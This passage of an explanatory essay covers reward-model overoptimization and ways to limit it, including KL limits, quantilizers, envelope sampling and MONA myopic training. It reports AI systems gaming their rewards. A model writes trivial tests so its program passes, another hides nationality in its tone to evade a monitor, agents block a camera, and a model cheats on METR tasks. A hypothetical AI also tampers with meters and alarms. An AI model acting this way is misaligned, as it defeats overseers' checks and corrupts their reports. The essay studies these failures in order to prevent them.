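They then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. When one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also ran an automated search for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Producing the best string it found 1 percent of the time would move the model over 13 nats away from the base model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it may have missed better ones.

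A developer can remove the problem by capping the score, but the cap may introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if all large losses received the same score. A cap on the water company's forecast savings would do little harm, because a forecast far above the total cost of leakage must be wrong.

### How true value rises and falls

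Overoptimization also happens without heavy tails. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those preferences. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded how the large one scored the results.

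True value rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the base model followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Four times the KL divergence at the peak therefore wipes out the entire gain. For the second curve the factor is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

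Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true value. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but the true value of its outputs peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Two of the findings count against KL divergence as a measure of safety. Reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other. The KL penalty also protected no better than stopping the training early, because true value at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this second result may depend heavily on their training settings.

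The pattern appears even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

It is less clear why true value would fall rather than level off. Independent errors that follow a bell curve would not make it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related, so that answers with large errors in their favor also tend to be bad. The water company's pressure cut fits this explanation, since lower pressure both saves water and lets in dirty groundwater.

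Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where true value starts to fall the "hacking threshold". Their theorem states that, for any bounded measure of true value, best-of-n sampling follows one of four patterns as selection gets stronger: true value keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or keeps falling.

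The theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose that answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of score have a true value of 1, as do those above the 99.999th percentile, and that all others have a true value of 0. The expected true value rises from 0.10 for a single draw to 0.93 for n = 30, falls to 0.10 for n = 10,000, and then rises again to almost 1 for n = 1,000,000. A single turning point is still likely where true value rises and falls only once as score increases, but a developer who finds one peak cannot assume that expected true value will keep falling beyond it.

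Khalaf and colleagues also introduce a way to approximate KL-penalized training without training. Best-of-Poisson sampling chooses the number of draws at random, as 1 plus a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring draw. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same expected score. No answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model, where μ + 1 is the average number of draws. A designer worried about rare disasters therefore gets nearly the same trade-off between score and KL divergence as with KL-penalized training, plus a limit on how much more likely any disastrous plan can become.

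### More cautious ways to select

Spending more computing power on best-of-n sampling can make the answers worse. Huang and colleagues designed a method that avoids this by approximating the best distribution under a chi-squared penalty. That distribution drops every answer below a certain score and multiplies the base model's probability of each remaining answer by a factor that grows linearly, not exponentially, with how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Their algorithm draws candidates from the base model and accepts or rejects them at random to approximate this distribution. Once there are enough draws, further ones only improve the approximation, so the true value of the answers doesn't collapse as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n sampling but did not fall under their method.

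Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Let C be the average density ratio of some good way of answering, compared with the base model, and let ε² be the score's mean squared error on the base model's answers. Every selection method then has cases where it falls short of the good way of answering by at least

¼ × √(Cε²).

If the typical error ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25, however careful the algorithm is. Only a more accurate score, or a base model that gives good answers more often, can remove it.

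Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. They instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score.

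The test used Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on three sets of reasoning problems. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
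| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every test, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked even better. The reward model evidently scored answers to those problems inaccurately, and a method that relies partly on its scores repeats some of its errors. A clearer test of the penalty would use a score that is accurate on most problems but badly wrong on a few.

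The penalty changes the score but not how hard the AI searches, so it has the same weakness as an impact penalty. A hard enough search may find bad answers that the small network happens to reproduce well. The penalty also doesn't help when the reward model overrates a familiar kind of bad answer.

### Bad outputs close to the base

No limit on distance from the base model protects against an error in a common output. Wahi demonstrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and two alternative scores, small enough to calculate exactly.

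| Output | Base probability | True value | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi compares three ways to pursue a score. An exponential tilt over all five outputs represents training a model's weights, and best-of-n sampling represents selection. A restricted tilt, which can shift probability only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount, represents rewriting the model's prompt.

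The first score greatly overrates the rare outputs 4 and 5. The base model's expected true value is 0.31. Training raises this value to 0.67, but it drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. Best-of-n sampling reaches 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as it selects output 5 more often. The restricted method ends at 0.60 because its limits prevent it from concentrating on output 5.

The second score overrates output 1, which the base model already produces half the time. All three methods now do harm. The restricted one ends with a true value of 0.04, although it makes output 1 only 1.8 times as likely, at a KL divergence of about 0.44 nats. A 0.5-quantilizer would do even worse, because it would always return output 1.

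In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely under the base model and the score overrates one of them. A distribution 0.28 nats from the base model avoids the overrated output, while one only 0.013 nats away favors it, so the closer distribution exploits the error. A distance limit restricts how far an AI can move towards errors in the score, but it doesn't indicate where those errors are.

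Real prompts may not behave like a restricted tilt. A one-line instruction can transform a model's behavior, so limiting the length of edits doesn't replace measuring how much the output changes. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly into the prompt, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

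### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Each of these methods has a setting to choose, such as n, λ or a KL limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimization will start to do harm. That point depends on how common huge errors are compared with hugely valuable outputs, and measuring this would require a formula for what people want. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, and suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

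This argument supports caution, but if developers don't know the breaking point, they also don't know how large a margin they need. The argument also concerns formulas for true value, whereas a developer may need only examples, and people can often judge an individual output that they couldn't have described in advance.

Khalaf and colleagues estimate the hacking threshold from such examples. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes answers that have both an ordinary score and a trusted rating, perhaps from a compute-intensive reward model. It ranks the answers by score and calculates how the expected trusted rating would change with n, without running best-of-n sampling again. It solves for the n at which the rating stops rising. In one test, score and true value disagreed only among the top 5 percent of answers. A tuned version of best-of-n sampling, which picks randomly among the n answers but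 favors high scores, achieved about 10 percent more true value than the ordinary version once n reached about 50.

Like any direct test, HedgeTune misses errors too rare to appear in its sample. For the water company, it would probably find the value of n beyond which ordinary mistakes make results worse, but it could easily set n so high that disasters outweigh savings.

Another approach is to work out the limit from how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a KL limit of K nats. In their mathematical model, the true value of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. No method can then improve on the base model by more than

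σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The data therefore justify a KL limit of roughly ln(pM). A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a looser one allows optimization that the data cannot guide. A hundred times as much data would raise the limit by only about 4.6 nats. Doubling the gain would take about the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, because the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm.

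Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgment and with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true value that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest reward model, growth with √(ln M) explained 99 percent of the variation, and growth with √M explained 80 percent. This supports the formula for the size of the peak, but it is less direct evidence for the rule about K, because the fit doesn't test whether the KL divergence at the peak grows with ln M. The theory also leaves out the water company's problem, because independent draws from a bell curve contain no group of disastrous plans that score well.

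For rare errors, which outputs get labeled matters more than how many. Developers usually label outputs from the current model, where the errors that optimization will later exploit hardly ever appear. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling outputs that an optimized model might produce. Its method, envelope sampling, is based on all the models that could result from training on a score that differs from the current one by no more than a set amount. Outputs are sampled in proportion to the highest probability that any of these models would assign them. In practice, a developer can train one model on the current score, draw outputs from it and keep the less likely ones more often. Experts label the sample, and the developer uses the labels to correct the score before the final training.

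In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. A stronger AI labeled eight notes, and another AI used them to revise the judge's instructions. Before training, 1.6 percent of the model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, and the average quality rating was 0.651. When the eight notes came from the original model, training with the revised judge raised the share to 19.8 percent and lowered the rating to 0.563. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0 percent and the rating rose to 0.658.

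A second experiment used trivia questions and a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time, and optimizing for the judge's score raised this to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels on the original model's answers, but was 2.1 percent after 256 labels from envelope sampling.

These results weaken the claim that no one can find the breaking point before reaching it. A developer can let a model overoptimize in a setting where its outputs have no effect, examine what it produces, and correct the score. This approach suits a plan generator because its plans have no effect until somebody carries them out.

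The method has limits. Its theory assumes that the true score lies within a set distance of the current one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede is usually impossible to verify. In the clinical experiment, an AI took the place of physicians. The method can also require many labels. If the score overrates K different outputs and each label corrects only one, the number of labels any sampling method needs grows in proportion to K ln K. A correction that generalizes, like the revised instructions for the clinical judge, needs far fewer labels. The labels also have to be right, which is hardest to ensure for plans that ranked at the top because they looked good.

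## Restricting a plan's horizon and scope

Limits on horizon and scope restrict how far into the future a plan may extend and how much of the world it may affect, whereas thresholds, quantilizers and distance penalties limit how an AI selects plans. Horizon and scope limits don't require a base distribution, so designers can use both even when they don't know how often people would propose each plan.

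### A three-step exploit

Suppose an AI makes one decision a month for the water company and earns a reward based on the savings the company records. The company calculates leakage as the water flowing into a district minus the water its customers use. A meter that under-reads the inflow would make leakage look lower, but an alarm compares each meter with its neighbors, and the company ignores readings that set it off. The AI can do honest work or tamper with the measurements:

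| Month | Honest work | Reward | Tampering | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair a main | 1 | Install a meter that reads low | 0 |
| 2 | Repair another main | 1 | Switch off the alarm | 0 |
| 3 | Report the savings | 1 | Report the savings | 10 |

An AI that adds up the rewards for all three months prefers tampering, by 10 to 3. A myopic AI counts only the current month's reward, so it repairs a main in month 1 and another in month 2. It has no reason to start tampering, even if it understands the whole scheme.

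Discounting future rewards prevents tampering less reliably than ignoring them. If each month of delay multiplies a reward by γ, tampering still earns a higher discounted total when 10γ² is more than 1 + γ + γ², which is true for any γ above about 0.39. If the final reward were 1,000 instead of 10, γ would have to be below about 0.03 to prevent tampering. With a strict cutoff, the size of the later reward makes no difference.

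A two-month horizon is also enough here, unless the first step happens by accident. If a contractor installs a faulty meter in month 1, an AI that looks two months ahead will switch off the alarm, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 1. A fully myopic AI would still repair the main. But if the faulty meter raised the recorded savings at once, even a myopic AI would install it.

### How MONA adds foresight

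Myopia also removes the reason for useful preparation. A survey of old pipes saves nothing in month 1, even if it would make every later repair more effective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to encourage such preparation without encouraging the exploit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training treats each step of a task separately:

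1. The AI takes the step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
3. The training program adds this estimate, called the approval, to any immediate reward. The higher the total, the more likely the AI becomes to take such a step again.
4. Rewards from later steps have no effect on the training of this one.

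In situation s, the AI therefore learns to take the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the expected sum of all later rewards in place of A.

An engineer at the water company might give the pipe survey an approval of 2, and the repair and the new meter 0 each. The survey then beats the repair by 2 to 1, and the meter comes last. The engineer only has to see no reason why the meter would help, and doesn't have to suspect it. Adding the same approvals to ordinary reinforcement learning would not prevent tampering, because the final reward of 10 would still count in month 1.

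Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a diagram of causes and effects. An AI has an incentive to control anything that its action affects and that in turn affects its reward. Under MONA, only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval meet this condition, so the AI has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It does have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

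### Tests with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback on each step. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and had only two steps each.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned rewards for tests that were valid and correct, and then for a program that passed them. It earned no reward for writing tests that covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in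 training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.4.

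The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's $5,000 loan as small relative to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it added that the amount was "still significant". The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on its decisions.

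The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid where an AI had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An AI that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tabulates the published results. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this exploit 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behavior 7.7 percent of the time. MONA never produced the exploit and produced the intended behavior 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also removed the exploit from an AI that had started out using it every time.

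The researchers also varied the horizon in the grid. Longer horizons made the exploit more common, but an AI with a less reliable overseer needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the AI could look further ahead before it found the exploit. A designer outside the laboratory wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes. Longer horizons don't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem where an AI that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

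These results show that blocking the flow of later rewards can remove an exploit, but they show less about how well approval works, because the approval on the grid came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions, bidders settled on normal bidding under both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, although those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning first experimented with collusion. Long exploits therefore don't always appear, even where they would earn more reward.

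Heath replaced the grid's perfect approval with approval from a trained classifier, which estimated how likely each step was to be part of the intended behavior and how likely it was to be part of the exploit. The AI's reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the AI never used the exploit but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly did one run per setting. An AI that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to exploit anything, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifier also learned from labeled examples of the exploit, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize one.

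### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

An AI trained with MONA can do better than its overseer could alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would expect to earn from then on, the AI does at least as well as the expert. At each point it can choose the step that would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of it.

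But MONA relies on the overseer to recognize a good step. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably have given it low approval. Because MONA discourages plans that get low approval, it discourages brilliant plans that nobody understands as well as harmful ones.

A designer can raise the ceiling by basing approval on more than the overseer's own judgment, at some cost in safety. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly as follows, from safest to least safe:

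| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Judges whether the step fits a plan that the overseer could complete | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
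| Completes the task in a simulation and uses the score | The AI may steer the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the AI complete the task in a simulation and uses the score | The AI can learn any exploit that works in the simulation |
| Lets the AI complete the task for real and uses the score | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers tested something close to the fourth option in the loan setting. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The exploit returned because the fixed model responded to the summary's tone.

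### Exploits that take one step

MONA does not protect against a single bad step that the overseer approves. In the programming test, for example, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Asking the AI to explain its steps may help the overseer see the value of an unfamiliar step, but it also lets the AI win approval with a persuasive argument.

If a plan generator writes a whole plan in one document and a person rates the document, the plan is a single step, however many years it covers. To benefit from MONA, the company would have to request and judge the plan in smaller pieces. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. The second condition can be impossible to meet. Turning down one valve is about as small as a step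 can be, but it is enough to draw dirty groundwater into the pipes, and an engineer who doesn't know about the groundwater will approve it.

Myopic training also doesn't guarantee that an AI will think only one step ahead. A language model that learned to predict one word at a time can write a coherent essay, and it may have picked up long-term aims from its training text. MONA doesn't reward the AI for pursuing such aims, but may not remove them.

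### Chaining short plans together

Limiting each plan doesn't limit the total change that a series of plans can make. Suppose the generator may propose only one month's work, and each month it proposes lowering the pressure by 1 percent. Each cut looks harmless, but after three years the pressure will be about 30 percent lower. A manager who compares each proposal only with the month before would never review the whole change. Comparing each proposal with the original pressure would reveal the problem, but only if someone has thought to track pressure.

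Software can do the chaining too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as language models with lasting goals, a memory and access to tools. The surrounding program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, adds the result to the memory and repeats the process.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is different, because each attempt depends on what earlier ones revealed. By the same reasoning, short plans add up to a long plan only if something carries information between them. Designers can remove the AI's memory, but it could still leave information in a maintenance log or in the position of a valve.

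Chaining alone doesn't bring back the incentive to tamper. In the three-month example, a myopic AI makes all three decisions and still repairs the mains. But the incentive returns if someone selects whole chains by their results, which is ordinary reinforcement learning at a slower pace. Suppose the company runs its AI in 50 districts for a year, then trains the next version on the decisions made in the five districts with the lowest recorded leakage. A district where a meter happened to read low would probably be among them, and the next version would learn to install meters that read low.

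The overseer can cause the same problem even if nobody retrains the AI by hand. An engineer who notices that districts with new meters report large savings may start approving new meters. Overseers need to learn from experience, so the company can't hide all results from them, but it could judge those results with measurements that the AI can't affect.

### Bounded tasks, permitted actions and budgets

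Limits on scope work at any horizon, and designers can set them without changing how the AI learns. Each of the three main kinds blocks some harms and misses others:

| Limit | Example | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Save $2 million in one district by December | Work that spreads to other districts or continues after the goal | Extreme ways of reaching the goal |
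| Restricted actions | Schedule repairs and adjust ten listed valves | Dangerous actions that the designers foresaw | Harmful uses and combinations of permitted actions |
| Budget | Spend at most $500,000, one day and 1,000 tool calls | Spare equipment and very long searches | Cheap harm, and work passed to something outside the budget |

The pressure cut can pass all three. It saves the money in one district before December, uses a listed valve and costs almost nothing.

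A bounded task needs a deadline for benefits but not for harms. If the generator ignores everything after December, it won't penalize a plan that saves money by postponing maintenance, even if the pipes burst in January as a result. The company could instead count savings only until December and subtract any damage it expects later. This again depends on someone foreseeing the damage.

Restricted action sets work best in systems that people understand well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages a data center and may choose any settings within a safe range. They doubt this would work for general-purpose agents, because there are usually many ways to bring about the same result. For instance, even if the water company set a minimum opening for every valve, the AI could still lower the pressure by opening several hydrants at once. A rule about the pressure itself would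 cover both methods but would require sensors throughout the network.

For agents that use software, Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool only the permissions it needs, running programs in an isolated environment, and having people approve certain actions or take over. Even necessary permissions carry some risk. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user doing anything. An assistant has to read email to handle it, so removing that permission would have made Copilot much less useful.

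Qi and colleagues also list budgets for money, energy, response time and tokens. A budget is easier to enforce than a low-impact penalty, because ordinary software can count dollars and tool calls but nobody has a reliable measure of side effects. The count must include anything the AI sets in motion, since an automatic valve controller might take ten tool calls to install and then make thousands of adjustments a day. Time limits can also be misleading. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so an agent with a one-hour limit might do most of a day's work.

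Tight budgets would restrict how people now use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. A budget equal to the cost of a human researcher would rule out such use, whether or not the work was dangerous.

### What a short horizon now gives up

In 2025, limiting agents to short tasks barely reduced their usefulness, because they couldn't do long ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and an AI's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how far ahead it plans or how long it runs.

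Time horizons grew quickly, and the measurements became less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few of METR's tasks were that long. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

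Cheating made it almost impossible to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The differences between them suggest that long tasks with automatic scoring offer many opportunities for the kind of exploit that MONA is meant to discourage.

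METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

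Suppose a designer lets an AI work for only the equivalent of one human hour before an overseer judges the step. A 40-hour task then needs at least 40 judgments. At ten minutes each, these take nearly seven hours, which still saves most of a work week. If task lengths keep doubling at the same rate, the longest tasks will be about ten times as long in a year and will need about 67 hours of judging. Overseers could allow longer steps only if they could judge them accurately.

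Making steps very short may also add little reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Cutting a five-hour step into half-hour steps should therefore make each step much easier for the AI, but cutting those into three-minute steps would help much less and require ten times as many judgments.

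A short horizon gives up less than METR's tests suggest, because agents are less capable in everyday work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's own data with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. For the length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates are 33 times what OpenAI's data indicate and 41 times what Google's indicate. Faisal reports that Naam derived lengths of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google from those data. If the companies' data include impossible tasks, the gap is exaggerated, as Naam discusses. Still, if an agent often goes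 wrong within half an hour, someone has to check its work every half hour anyway.

MONA may also give up little where results are slow or hard to define, such as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply there because it needs a result to reward. MONA can use an overseer's approval, which is available at once, but AI overseers probably cannot yet supply it reliably. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

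## Whether the limits remove the risk or only make it rarer

These limits restrict how a generator picks plans without testing whether the plans are dangerous, so their effect on a dangerous plan depends on why the generator would pick it. Myopic training can remove that reason, as in the camera experiment, where MONA never produced the exploit. Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and distance penalties only change how often a dangerous plan turns up, and they can make it more or less common.

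### Three sources of danger

A plan may be dangerous because the score overrates something people would almost never do, because people make the same mistake themselves, or because the goal calls for drastic means. The table gives an example of each for the water company, with assumed frequencies. A 0.01-quantilizer can make a plan at most 100 times as likely as it is among the engineers' own plans.

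| Source of danger | Example | How often engineers propose it | Highest rate under a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the score | Alter the billing records so that leaked water counts as sold | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| An ordinary mistake | Cut the pressure until groundwater seeps in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A drastic goal | End all leakage by shutting off the supply | 9 in 10 million | 9 in 100,000 |

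Limits work best against exploits. A generator that always returns the top-scoring plan might alter the records every time, while the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10 million requests. In MIRI's example, an AI reduces cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. People would find that plan bizarre, so a quantilizer is less likely to choose it. MIRI applies the same reasoning to plans for seizing control of resources. The protection is weaker if a language model supplies the base distribution, because that distribution may already contain some deceptive plans.

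With ordinary mistakes, the company is less safe using the quantilizer than using its engineers' plans without selecting among them. The pressure cut scores well, so the quantilizer keeps it and drops harmless plans. The quantilizer gives no protection against a mistake that is common enough, such as a score that overrates an output the base model already produces half the time.

A drastic goal creates a different problem. Suppose the city orders the company to end all leakage by December, and a plan scores 1 if it would achieve this and 0 if it wouldn't. One in a million of the engineers' plans would succeed, and nine out of ten of those work by shutting off the supply. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer meets the goal 1 time in 10,000, and at q = 0.000001 it always does. At both values and any between them, nine out of ten successes involve shutting off the supply, because a quantilizer draws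 successful plans in the same proportions as the engineers would propose them. A stricter limit, meaning a larger q, therefore lowers the chance of a shutoff only by lowering the chance of success in the same proportion.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumors because that is the quickest way to run trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older language model, which refused and explained why it would be wrong. An AI that understands instructions this well may not take a goal so literally, and the city doesn't want its water shut off. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a search that ranks plans by a score will behave, unless the model's judgment also sets the score. Understanding the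 goal also doesn't help if every known way of achieving it is dangerous.

### A hundred requests

The 1/q bound covers a single choice. If each request has a probability p of ending in disaster, and the requests are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in N requests is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For the water company's pressure cut, this gives the following results, assuming the company carries out every plan it receives.

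| Source of plans | One request | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

A disaster becomes more likely than not after 69 requests to the 0.01-quantilizer, compared with about 6,900 requests to the engineers. The company may also adopt more plans if it uses a generator, because each one takes so little effort to produce.

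The company could choose q based on the total risk across its requests instead of the risk from one plan. To kethe chance of any disaster in 100 requests below 5 percent, it would need a chance per request below about 1 in 2,000, which means a q of about 0.2. To keep the total at 1 percent, it would have to use the engineers' plans without any selection.

These figures depend on the requests being independent. Suppose instead that every high-scoring plan uses the same new pipe lining, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the lining poisons the water. The chance of any disaster is then 1 percent whether there is one request or 100, but after 100 requests a disaster would affect every district at once.

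### Limiting each step separately

The risk can grow much faster if a generator quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Each step may become up to 1/q times as likely, so a particular sequence of T steps may become up to

(1/q)ᵀ

times as likely.

Suppose the engineers raise or lower the water pressure by 1 percent each month, at random and with equal odds. They would lower it 36 times in a row in about one of every 69 billion three-year periods. A generator that quantilizes each month's decision at q = 0.5 chooses only from the better-scoring half of the options. If lower pressure always scores better, the generator lowers it every month. Each monthly cut is ordinary, but together they form a sequence that people would almost never produce and that the generator is certain to produce.

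A smaller example shows how much the score rises with the extra risk. An AI names two numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The base distribution chooses both at random, so the average score is 1. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 applied to the pair picks at random among pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and averages about 1.67. If it is applied to each number separately, both numbers are at least 0.875 and the average score is 1.875. But if harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875, quantilizing the pair makes harm 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, and quantilizing each number separately makes it 64 times as likely.

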